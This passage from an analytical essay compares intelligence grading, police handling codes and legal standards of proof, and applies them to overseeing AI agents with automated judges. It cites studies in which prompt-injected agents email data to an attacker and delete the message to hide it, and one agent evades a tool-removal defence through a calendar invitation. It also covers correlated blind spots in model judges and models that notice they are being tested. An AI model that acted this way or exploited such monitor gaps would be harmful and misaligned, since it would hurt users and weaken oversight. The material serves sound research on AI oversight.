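Samet wanted to replace both scales with a single probability that the report is true, based on all the evidence, including the source's record. Of the 37 captains, 21 also preferred a single scale. Decision-makers could compare such a number directly with a threshold, and "70%" leaves less room for interpretation than "probably true". But 50% could mean that strong evidence points both ways or that there is no evidence, and those situations call for different responses. Samet would have kept a separate record of each source's reliability, which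 would partly solve this problem.

US intelligence analysts are supposed to state how probable an event is independently of how confident they are in that estimate, but Daniel Irwin and David Mandel found that both analysts and non-experts treat the two as connected. As Kelly and colleagues point out, this is reasonable because anyone who puts an event at 99% has left almost no room for doubt. Irwin and Mandel propose giving raters a list of questions to ask about each piece of information, and having several people rate it separately before someone combines their answers. Using several raters seems promising, since extra raters made GRADE ratings more reliable, but it would not help if they all relied on the same false assumption.

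### What a grade permits

The Admiralty Code contains no rules about action, so even perfect grades would not settle what anyone may do with a B2 report. If B2 means an 81% chance that the report is true, as it did on average for Samet's captains, a B2 report of an ambush is ample reason to reroute a convoy but a poor reason to shell the village where the attackers are supposedly hiding.

British police forces attach more instructions to each report. College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* explains their 3×5×2 system, which has three source grades, five information grades and two handling codes. Here the source gets the number: 1 for reliable, 2 for untested and 3 for not reliable. The information gets the letter, which depends mostly on how the source came to know it:

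- A: the source knows it first-hand, like an officer who saw something on patrol.
- B: the source heard it from someone else, but independent first-hand information supports it.
- C: the source heard it from someone else.
- D: nobody can assess it, as with many anonymous tips.
- E: staff suspect that it is false.

Courts have used a similar two-part test for informants, asking whether they are truthful and how they know. How someone learned something is a more definite question than how true it seems, so the rater's opinion of the source has less room to influence the answer. But a first-hand witness can be mistaken, or can lie about having been there.

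The police scheme also doesn't clearly separate untested sources from unreliable ones. A source counts as reliable only if it is competent and its past information has generally been right. Under the guidance, staff should record a source that fails either test as "not reliable". Read literally, that rule covers every new source, even though the "untested" grade exists for new sources.

The handling codes govern who may receive a report and what they may do with it. Under code P, police may share it for a policing purpose, after considering who wants it and why. Under code C, they may share it only on conditions, three of which limit action:

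- A1, covert development: staff may combine the report with other intelligence but may not act on it directly. They need the originator's permission to act on anything they derive from it.
- A2, covert use: staff may act on it secretly but may not use it by itself as evidence or to support an arrest.
- A3, overt use: staff may act on it openly, for purposes that its owner specifies.

This comes much closer to a license than anything in the Admiralty Code, but the grade does not determine the condition. If a proven informant personally saw where a gang keeps its guns, the report is graded 1A, yet its originator might allow only covert development of the intelligence, because a raid would reveal who had talked. The grades influence action more loosely. Staff should seek corroboration before they act on an untested or unreliable source, and an earlier version of the guidance, College of Policing's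 *Intelligence report*, includes a matrix that indicates how much confidence to place in a report.

AI developers may have a similar reason to use even an accurate probe only to flag sessions for review, because they could lose a useful warning if they trained a model against it.

### Curveball

In October 2002, a joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies concluded with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Post-war investigators found that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks a decade earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* (2005) reports a presidential commission's finding that the conclusion rested almost entirely on one Iraqi defector, a chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He described a fleet of mobile laboratories that made biological weapons out of inspectors' sight.

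Germany's intelligence service controlled access to Curveball and passed what he said to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA distributed almost 100 reports from him. Its human-intelligence branch did not try to check whether he was truthful, because it saw itself as a conduit and thought validating sources was the analysts' job. The analysts, who had no access to him, could assess only what he said. They found it detailed, technically sound and consistent with what they already believed about Iraq.

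Under the Admiralty Code, an unvetted source deserved an F and a plausible story perhaps a 3. The October estimate instead called Curveball a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". The word apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but a reader would naturally have taken it as a judgment of the man. The police scheme might not have graded the information more accurately, because Curveball claimed first-hand knowledge, which normally earns an A.

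Curveball's hundred reports all depended on his honesty, so if he was lying about the laboratories, they could all be false. Three other people had reported mobile facilities, but only once each. US intelligence had already declared one of them a fabricator, and another took back his story after the war. Satellite images confirmed some of the buildings Curveball had described, but as a CIA officer argued at the time, this showed only that he had been there, not that he knew of any weapons work. A liar who had visited the site could have described the buildings just as well, so the match had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

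A CIA memorandum from December 2002 listed as further support that US contractors had replicated Curveball's design and that it worked. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later concluded that no replication took place and that there were apparently only drawings.

Analysts also explained away evidence against Curveball. When images of one site showed a wall across the path he said the vehicles used, they speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to fool satellites. Once they counted contrary evidence as a sign of concealment, almost nothing could have lowered their estimate.

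Meanwhile, several officials doubted Curveball himself. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he was hungover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In early 2001, the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In autumn 2002, a German official told a CIA division chief that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator.

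CIA staff argued about Curveball at a meeting that December, but a summary of the meeting played down the doubts, and the criticism seems to have grown milder as it moved up the hierarchy. The people involved dispute who told whom. According to the Los Angeles Times, nobody passed the concerns on to Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who presented the mobile laboratories to the United Nations in February 2003. Travel records later showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq at the time of a deadly laboratory accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

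If every report had carried an F, Powell could have seen that nobody had vetted the source, without relying on a chain of officials to warn him. But a grade helps only if it stays attached to the report and somebody keeps it up to date. The DIA announced in May 2002 that one of the supposed corroborating sources was a fabricator, but it didn't recall his report or attach the warning to it. By July, analysts were using the report again, and it contributed to the October estimate and Powell's speech.

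The DIA has since begun reissuing such reports with the warning attached, but when the commission reported in 2005, the agencies still had no electronic way to trace which finished assessments relied on which sources. Overseers who discover that an automated judge is faulty similarly need records to trace the actions it approved and the models trained on its scores.

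## Legal standards of proof and what each permits

The Admiralty Code grades reports but does not specify what anyone may do with them. American courts set how strong the evidence must be before an official may take a particular action, such as stopping a driver or jailing a defendant. Lawyers call this requirement a standard of proof, and it is higher for actions that take more away from someone.

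The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes the standards as a hierarchy. This table adds their main uses outside criminal law.

| Standard | What it requires | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Hunch | A feeling with no specific facts behind it | No stop, search or arrest |
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that reasonably suggest a crime | A brief stop or a pat-down for weapons |
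| Probable cause | A "fair probability" of a crime | An arrest or a search |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | Civil liability, such as having to pay damages |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Commitment to a mental hospital, or ending a parent's rights |
| Proof beyond a reasonable doubt | A firm conviction of guilt | A criminal conviction |

Legal standards of proof come closest of the three older schemes to tying each grade of evidence to a permission. The grade applies to all the evidence together, not to a single witness or document. Weak evidence can permit a small intrusion that may produce better evidence. For example, a stop based on reasonable suspicion may reveal facts that amount to probable cause for an arrest. An overseer could treat a doubtful alarm the same way, by pausing an agent long enough to read its recent commands.

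Probable cause requires less than its name suggests. The Supreme Court held that an officer who found cocaine in a car had probable cause to arrest all three people in it, because nothing singled out one of them. If only one of them owned the drugs, two of the arrests were mistakes.

Judges have to reach a decision even when the evidence is poor. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) explains that burden-of-proof rules resolve such cases. In a criminal trial, the defendant goes free unless the state proves its case. Similarly, an agent that wants to delete a folder would have to leave it in place unless there is enough evidence that deleting it is safe.

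### Why different acts need different standards

The outcome of the U.S. Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970) depended on the standard of proof. A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The boy's lawyer objected that the evidence did not prove this beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge agreed, but said state law required only a preponderance of the evidence. The New York court sent the boy to a training school for 18 months, with possible extensions until he turned 18. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every element of a crime, for children as well as adults.

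Justice John Marshall Harlan, citing an article by John Kaplan, explained the different standards by how harmful each of the two possible errors would be. He considered the errors about equally bad in a dispute over money, but thought it far worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court chose a standard between preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Frank Addington's mother had asked a court to commit him indefinitely to a mental hospital. The Court thought a preponderance too weak because a person who may lose their liberty should not have to bear half the risk of error. It did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt because doctors and relatives continue to observe a patient and can correct a wrongful commitment, and because wrongly releasing someone who is seriously ill harms that person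 too. The Court also doubted that psychiatrists could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was ill and likely to be dangerous.

The threshold is lower because correctable mistakes do less harm and leaving someone untreated is also harmful. The limits of psychiatry make good evidence hard to get, but that difficulty justifies a lower standard only if failing to act would also do serious harm. An AI developer might argue that weaker evidence should be enough to release a model because no test can prove it safe. To borrow the Court's reasoning, the developer would have to show that withholding the model does harm comparable to leaving sick people untreated.

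The same act can also require less evidence when a court already knows something relevant. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed people acquitted of a crime by reason of insanity to be committed indefinitely on a preponderance of the evidence. The Court had worried in *Addington* that a jury might commit someone over a few odd but harmless acts, which is less likely when the person's trial has already established a criminal act.

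### Anonymous tips

An anonymous caller would get an F under the Admiralty Code, meaning that the source's reliability cannot be judged. American courts used to reject many tips from such sources under a two-part test of whether the informant was truthful and how the informant knew the information. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court replaced that test with an overall judgment based on all the circumstances.

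Police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, had received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple, Lance and Sue Gates, of dealing drugs. It predicted that Sue would drive to Florida in early May and that Lance would fly down a few days later to drive the car back loaded with drugs. The police could not tell who had written the letter or how the writer knew, so it failed the old test. But they confirmed that Lance flew to Florida and set off north by car the next morning. The Court held that the letter and the police's findings together amounted to probable cause. Under the new approach, strength on one part of the old test can make up for weakness on the other, and so can independent confirmation.

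An overall judgment is closer to how evidence combines under the odds formula, where one high likelihood ratio can offset a low one. But it also gives a judge who wants a particular answer more room to reach it, and two separate questions would have made the gap in the evidence easier to see.

*Alabama v. White* (1990) applied the same approach to a traffic stop. A caller told police that Vanessa White would leave her apartment at a particular time in a brown Plymouth station wagon with a broken taillight. The caller said she would drive to Dobey's Motel with about an ounce of cocaine in a brown attaché case. Officers watched her leave, followed her most of the way to the motel and stopped her. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they had reasonable suspicion. A neighbour could have described the car, but someone who could predict White's movements probably knew her well.

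In *Alabama v. White and Its Progeny*, Smith and Jacobs (1996) question whether the tip could justify the stop. Someone who knew White's plans might not have known what was in her attaché case, and an acquaintance with a grudge could have predicted the trip just as well.

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that police may not frisk someone solely because he matches the description in an anonymous tip that he has a gun. A caller had told Miami police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop had a gun. Officers found three young men there, one of them a 15-year-old in a plaid shirt, and saw nothing suspicious. They frisked the 15-year-old and found a gun. The Department of Justice argued in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* that promptly confirming the visible details of such a tip could be enough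 to justify a frisk. The Court reasoned that an accurate description helps police find the person the caller means, but that the tip must also be "reliable in its assertion of illegality".

The boy would have been wearing the same shirt whether or not he had a gun, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Confirming the shirt was therefore almost no evidence of a gun, just as the buildings Curveball described were almost no evidence of weapons. The caller turned out to be right, but that did not help the police because the Court considered only what the officers knew before the frisk. Approvals of an agent's actions should be judged the same way, so an overseer who allows a risky command on poor evidence has made a bad decision even if nothing goes wrong.

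The U.S. Supreme Court also refused to create an exception for tips about guns, but it left open whether a great enough danger, such as a report of someone carrying a bomb, could justify a search without any showing that the tip was reliable. Such an exception would be consistent with a threshold that falls as the harm of doing nothing rises.

In *Prado Navarette v. California* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that a 911 call gave highway patrol officers reasonable suspicion of drunk driving. The caller had reported that a silver Ford pickup ran her off the road. Officers found the truck 19 miles farther south about 18 minutes after the call. One followed it for five minutes, saw no bad driving and pulled it over anyway. The officers smelled marijuana and found 30 pounds of it. The majority considered the call reliable enough because the caller claimed to have experienced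 the incident herself and seemed to have reported it promptly, and because a false report to 911 carries some risk of being traced.

Justice Antonin Scalia objected that even a truthful caller had given little evidence of drunkenness, since drivers can also be distracted, careless or angry. He guessed, admitting he had no data, that drunk drivers were responsible for 0.1% of careless, reckless or intentional traffic violations, and said the majority would need a share of at least 1 in 10 or 1 in 20. The share is presumably higher among incidents serious enough to prompt a 911 call, but the majority offered no figure.

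The majority and Scalia also disagreed about what the five minutes of good driving showed. The majority thought a drunk driver might simply drive more carefully after noticing a police car. Scalia replied that drunk people cannot choose to drive well. If the guilty can fake good behaviour while someone is watching, that behaviour is weak evidence of innocence. AI developers face the same problem when a model can detect that it is being tested.

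### Confessions and polygraphs

Courts also restrict some kinds of evidence even when it looks convincing in a particular case. In *Opper v. United States* (1954), a man convicted of illegally paying a government employee had made incriminating statements to federal investigators. The Supreme Court held that such statements cannot support a conviction without substantial independent evidence that they are trustworthy, although this evidence does not have to prove the whole crime. The Court found enough such evidence and upheld the conviction.

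One reason for the rule is that suspects under pressure sometimes make false statements, and overeager investigators can make this worse. A confession is persuasive because people rarely expect anyone to invent something so damaging to themselves. An AI model's reassuring self-report lacks even this reason to be believed, since it doesn't damage the model. Requiring independent support would also help settle what counts as corroboration. A log of the commands an agent ran could support its account, but the agent repeating the account could not.

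Polygraphs ("lie detectors") record bodily responses, such as pulse and breathing, while a person answers questions. Edward Scheffer, a US airman, passed a polygraph in which he denied using drugs, but a urine sample he had given a few days earlier tested positive for methamphetamine. He wanted to use the polygraph result in his defence at a court-martial. Military rules banned all polygraph evidence, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). The Court noted that estimates of polygraph accuracy ranged from 87% to little better than a coin toss.

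Four justices also feared that jurors would defer to a polygraph expert instead of judging for themselves whether a witness was honest. Four others agreed with the result but not with that argument. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that the Defense Department itself used polygraphs extensively.

The government can use a signal to decide whom to question further even if it considers the signal too unreliable for a verdict. The same could be true of a probe, which also measures something other than a subject's words. But a complete ban on using the signal to reach a verdict discards any information it contains, including information that favours the accused. Such a ban makes most sense when the signal's reliability is unknown or when decision-makers would give it too much weight even after a warning.

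### What the standards mean in numbers

Courts nearly always define the standards in words. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey that asked 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, to translate them into percentages. Its results appear below beside those of McCauliff's (1982) survey of 195 federal judges. The standard deviation measures how widely the 124 judges' answers varied around the average.

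| Standard | Average, 124 judges | Standard deviation | Average, McCauliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 42% | 22.5 points | 31% |
| Probable cause | 50% | 16.6 points | 46% |
| Preponderance | 54% | 5.4 points | 56% |
| Clear and convincing | 73% | 10.6 points | about 75% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90% | 7.0 points | 90% |

The averages rise in the right order, and the average for reasonable doubt is almost the same in both surveys. It is also close to 10/11, the probability Ligertwood calculated by assuming that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

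The judges agreed much less about the standards that govern the police. For probable cause, the range within one standard deviation of the average was about 33% to 66%, so two judges could agree on how likely a suspect is to be guilty and still disagree about whether the police may make an arrest. Their average for probable cause was only about five points below their average for preponderance, which is supposed to be a clearly higher standard. Small differences may be unreliable, because the judges answered in steps of five points and could not choose 51%.

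Jurors seem to distinguish the standards less well than judges do. Around 1970, Rita Simon and Linda Mahan surveyed judges, jurors and students for *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*. On a scale of 0 to 10, the judges put preponderance at 6.1 and reasonable doubt at 8.9. The 69 jurors put them at 7.3 and 7.9. If jurors apply the standards that way, civil plaintiffs have to prove more than the law requires, and prosecutors can win with less than judges would demand. A 1996 study of 480 adults eligible for jury service found that they put the prosecution's burden even lower, at an average of 61%.

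Jurors appear to apply standards of proof more as intended when their instructions include probabilities. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review of research on how jurors understand their instructions, found that purely verbal definitions did not have the intended effect on verdicts. When the instructions included probabilities, such as the 51%, 71% and 91% used in one experiment, plaintiffs won less often as the standard became stricter.

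Many judges still reject numerical standards of proof. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, thought it unhelpful to ask jurors whether the probability of guilt was above 75, 95 or 99 percent. *In re As.H.* (2004) shows how numbers can mislead. The only evidence against a boy accused of robbery was the victim's identification, and she rated her certainty as "seven or eight" out of ten. An appeals court in Washington, D.C., overturned the finding of guilt, partly because judges surveyed by Simon and Mahan had set the threshold for proof beyond a reasonable doubt higher than that. The majority wrote that very few judges, if any, would accept 80%, but about a third of the judges in the survey had given that figure. A witness's confidence also differs from the probability that she is right. To estimate that probability, a court would need to know how often witnesses who say "seven or eight"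 identify the right person. Likewise, interpreting a model's stated confidence of 80% requires knowing how often the model is right when it gives that figure.

### Whether a probability can be enough

Kaplow argues in "Burden of Proof" (*Yale Law Journal*, 2012) that if the aim is to improve people's lives overall, the strength of evidence required for liability should depend on how the rule affects behaviour, rather than being set at a fixed probability. Accepting weaker evidence deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones that might look harmful.

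Suppose that half the factories an inspector takes to court have polluted a river, and that the evidence against each has a likelihood ratio of 10. The probability of guilt is then 91%, and the inspector wins under a preponderance standard. The fines deter pollution, and soon only 5% of the factories taken to court have polluted. The same evidence now gives a probability of 34%, so the inspector loses, and factories have less reason to stay clean. An automated judge could face the same problem. If agents learn to avoid what it blocks, a larger share of its alarms will be false, and its overseers may wrongly conclude that they no longer need it.

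Kaplow's approach requires estimates of deterrence that courts seldom have. It could also justify punishing someone who is probably innocent if doing so deterred enough harm, which many people would consider unjust.

Another objection is that even a high probability may not justify a verdict. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The organisers pick a spectator at random and sue him for the price of a ticket. With no other evidence, the probability that he got in without paying is 50.1%, which meets a standard of "more likely than not". But the organisers could win against every spectator on the same evidence, including the 499 who paid. Cohen took this as a reason to doubt that proof in court is a matter of ordinary probability.

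One reply is to accept the result. Finding against everyone makes 499 mistakes and finding for everyone makes 501, so if the two errors are equally bad, the organisers should win. Another reply is that the organisers ought to have better evidence, such as ticket stubs or a witness, and their failure to produce any suggests that it would not have helped them. That could bring the probability that a given spectator did not pay below one half. But the missing evidence would make little difference if 990 of the 1,000 had not paid, and many people would still be reluctant to hold a random spectator liable.

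David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered a different explanation in 2012, which is that the statistic would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid. Verdicts based on it would therefore give nobody a reason to buy a ticket. An eyewitness who reported seeing him climb the fence, however, probably would not have done so if he had paid and come in through the gate.

This also helps explain why courts accept DNA evidence, even though it is also statistical. The real culprit's DNA is nearly certain to match, and a random innocent person's is extremely unlikely to, so the likelihood ratio can be enormous. Being in the rodeo's seats has a likelihood ratio of 1, because everyone who paid was there too, so the 50.1% is only a base rate.

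A base rate may be enough to approve an agent's commands. If 99.9% of deletions in a temporary folder are safe, allowing the next one without a closer look is unfair to nobody. But in training, a model can't learn how to behave from a signal that is the same whatever it does, just as holding every attendee liable because most entered without paying would not encourage anyone to buy a ticket.

### When the event is rare

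A low base rate can also keep a fairly good predictor far below a legal standard. In many US courts, judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial with the help of tools that label some of them a high risk for violence. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates how good such a tool would have to be for its label to be right with a given probability:

required likelihood ratio = (target odds) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

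Here the likelihood ratio is how many times as often the tool flags people who are later arrested for violence as people who aren't. The target odds are 1 for a label that is right half the time, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The surveyed judges put preponderance, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt at roughly these three levels.

| Base rate | Right 50% of the time | Right 75% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
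|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| 5% | 19 | 57 | 171 |
| 3% | 32 | 97 | 291 |
| 1% | 99 | 297 | 891 |

In most places, between 2% and 5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony before trial. Pollanen estimates that current risk assessment tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. In public data on 4,743 people from Broward County, Florida, a widely used tool called COMPAS flagged 39.6% of those later arrested for violence and 9.2% of the rest, a ratio of 4.3. Of the people it flagged, 47% were later arrested for violence, but the share was that high only because the data used a broad definition of violence, which 17.3% of the people met. At a base rate of 3%, only 12% of those flagged would be arrested for violence. Courts would then have to detain eight or nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence, assuming detention does prevent it.

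Federal law requires clear and convincing evidence to detain someone as dangerous, although courts do not usually express that finding as a probability. Pollanen uses the percentages as a comparison, not as a legal requirement. By that comparison, the label alone falls far short of the standard.

Adjusting the tool's scores to match observed frequencies could replace "high risk" with an accurate "12%", but people would still be ranked in the same order, so the tool would not separate the dangerous from the harmless any better. A stricter cutoff could make the "high risk" label more reliable, but it would miss most of the people who go on to commit violence.

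The true base rate may be higher than the recorded one, because judges have already detained some of the most dangerous defendants. Pollanen replies that doubling the rate from 3% to 6% would only halve the required ratio, to about 16.

Heavy policing can make the labels less accurate. In one of Pollanen's calculations, two groups have the same 3% base rate, but the police watch one more closely, so its harmless members have more marks on their records. The label is right 64% of the time for the less-policed group and 11% for the other. These figures come from a simplified model with chosen inputs, but something similar could happen to agents that do security testing, because their legitimate commands often look like attacks.

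A label that is right 12% of the time may still justify a less intrusive step, such as a check-in or a closer look. Alarms from Anthropic's early judge had a far higher likelihood ratio, about 208 (83% / 0.4%). Yet if 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 17% of those alarms would be right. That is enough to hold a command while someone checks it, but far from enough to conclude that the agent meant harm.

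## Human labels and automated judges as training and grading signals

The value of an alarm or a pass depends on the judge's error rates, which someone has to measure against correct answers. Most of what an AI agent does has no set of correct answers to check against, so overseers rely on labels from people or other models. Developers use the same labels to grade and train models, and for both uses they need to know how reliable the labels are.

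### What agreement measures

A common first step is to have two raters label the same items and count how often they agree. This count can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers label 100 commands. Both call 85 of them safe, both call 5 dangerous, and they split on the remaining 10, with each reviewer calling 5 of those dangerous. They agree 90% of the time. But each reviewer called 90 commands safe, so if they had labelled at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

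kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is a fairer summary than the 90% agreement rate, since the reviewers agreed on only 5 of the 15 commands that either called dangerous.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, it can also treat ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart.

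### Three judges with the same blind spot

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested whether automated judges can grade how much harm an agent did. The agents worked in a simulated office with email, a calendar and shared files, and an attacker had planted instructions in material the agents would read. A program graded the worst outcome of each episode from 0 to 6. Three frontier models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) then graded 188 episodes from a plain account of the agent's actions, without seeing the program's grades.

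| Level | Worst outcome | Episodes judged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No harm | 94 |
| 1 | A control blocked the harmful action | 0 |
| 2 | Reversible, affects only the user | 0 |
| 3 | Irreversible, affects only the user | 11 |
| 4 | Reaches another person or shared data | 79 |
| 5 | Gives someone new access | 1 |
| 6 | A chain of increasingly harmful actions | 3 |

The three judges agreed very closely with one another (alpha of 0.91), and each gave exactly the same grade as the program on 86% to 97% of episodes. But all three gave a 4 to every level 6 chain. In a typical chain, an agent emails data to the attacker and then deletes the sent message. The judges' grade accounted for the email but not for the deletion that hid it.

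Alpha could not reveal this mistake, because judges who make the same mistake agree with one another. Of the 188 episodes, 173 were at level 0 or level 4, so the 0.91 mostly shows that the judges can tell a harmless episode from a leak. It provides very little information about the top of the scale, where a mistake would matter most. The judges missed all three chains, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could be as low as about 30%.

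The program's grades may also be wrong. Level 6 requires actions that become more severe at each step, but the study's list of tools ranks deleting an email (level 3) below sending one to an outsider (level 4). A judge that applied the definition literally could therefore justify a grade of 4. The judges' agreement shows that they apply the scale consistently, but deciding whether they or the program are right requires comparing their grades with what the agent did and how much damage it caused.

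A narrow automatic check can also be consistently wrong. The benchmark behind these episodes counted an attack as successful only if the agent sent an email to the attacker. By that measure, a defence that removed dangerous tools cut the attack's success rate from 40% to 0%, but one agent had still got the attacker's message out by putting it in a calendar invitation.

### Building an answer key

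The direct way to measure validity is to build a reference set, a sample of items whose labels people have good reason to trust. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, an evaluation company, does this. Experts apply a written standard to the same items. A senior expert settles individual disagreements, and the team rewrites any part of the standard that keeps causing them. If experts still disagree for good reasons, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. The company then adjusts an automated judge until it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another, or until its agreement with them stops improving.

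These labels are still opinions. When Forum AI's experts rated whether AI answers about the news were neutral, their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.72, so the answer key contained a good deal of judgment. A judge that matches such a key reproduces the experts' consensus, including any mistake they share.

Once a reference set exists, overseers can use it to correct a judge's scores. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the error rates that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses as an illustration. If it passes 60% of a model's answers, the share that are really correct is

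(0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%

This correction works only if the error rates from the reference set still apply. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that they may not, because a judge's errors can depend on what it reads. A judge tested on one agent's short, plain commands may have a different miss rate with an agent that surrounds each command with persuasive explanation. The judge's grade therefore applies only to the agent it was tested on, and grading it for a new agent requires new labels.

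### Estimating error rates without one

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for inferring each rater's error rates when nobody knows the correct answers. A simple version first treats the majority vote on each item as correct and estimates each rater's error rates on that basis. It then uses those rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate. It re-estimates the error rates from these probabilities and repeats the process until the estimates stop changing.

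This can work because how often judges agree depends on how accurate they are. Suppose judges A and B agree on 82% of commands, and judge C agrees with each of them on 58%. If the judges err independently, and each is as likely to be wrong about a safe command as a dangerous one, the only better-than-chance accuracies that fit are 90% for A and B and 60% for C. A and B would then both be right 81% of the time and both be wrong 1% of the time, which gives the observed 82%.

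Now suppose B is a copy of A. The two agree on everything, and C still agrees with each of them 58% of the time. The same calculation now gives A and B an accuracy of 100%, although A is still wrong one time in ten, because it counts their agreement on wrong answers as evidence of accuracy.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. When Kim and colleagues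 used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader overrated weaker models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

Newer judges also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Their average accuracy was 92%, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The paper estimates that the three together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. More independence is useful only if the added judges are also accurate. Adding eight more models, including five weaker ones, raised the estimate to 3.8 but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%.

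Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes on a test of logical inference. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority vote of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer. The Dawid-Skene method and weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors.

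Two judges that err on 10% and 5% of false claims would both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) that the true figure could be as high as 5%. They propose a check that requires neither an answer key nor independent errors. Both judges are asked about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both judges accept both statements, they must have shared an error. The check gives only a minimum for the shared error rate, because it can't distinguish two judges that accept the false statement and reject the true one from two judges that are right.

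### Ambiguous cases and unauthorised actions

A single agreement figure can hide the kinds of cases a judge handles worst. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 requests that each contained a hidden difficulty, and had language models judge how well four other models handled them. Three researchers labelled 50 of the responses without seeing the judges' labels. The researchers' average kappa with one another was 0.95. The judges matched the researchers' majority label 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

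In 14 of the 50, the difficulty was an ambiguity. For example, one request was for an email announcing a product's "go-live" date, but the timeline gave separate dates for the end of testing, technical access and the public launch. The researchers agreed with each other on all 14 responses, but the judges matched them on only 10 (kappa 0.55). The judges tended to reward responses that mentioned the uncertainty but still gave a definite answer, while the researchers wanted the model to ask. Fourteen responses are too few to measure the gap precisely, but it matters for agents because an instruction like "Clean up old branches" is ambiguous in the same way. A judge with this weakness would approve the deletion when the agent should have checked with the user.

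Even a correct label may not entitle an agent to act on it. *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues, 2026) had two small language models interpret the columns in two brain-imaging datasets. One column held diagnosis codes, with no record of whether 0 or 1 stood for schizophrenia. A model might guess correctly and still have no grounds for merging patients' data. The study therefore scored the label separately from the action, which could be to accept the label, attempt a repair, abstain or refer the case to a person.

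Changes in the models' label scores did not match changes in their actions. When the researchers showed Google's Gemma 4 an earlier proposal to check, its agreement with the reference labels hardly changed (85.7% to 87.0%), but its agreement with the reference actions rose from 40.9% to 83.0%. Alibaba's Qwen3 improved on labels, from 60.0% to 72.6%, but the share of cases in which it tried to commit without enough evidence rose from 20.0% to 35.2%, so someone tracking only its labels would have wrongly concluded that it was getting safer.

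Part of Gemma's improvement was inevitable, because a model cannot object to a proposal it hasn't seen. The researchers also wrote the rules that produced the reference answers, so a high score shows consistency with those rules. An overseer of the agent with the old folder still needs separate labels for whether the files are junk and whether the user's remark permits deleting them.

### Why training wears a signal out

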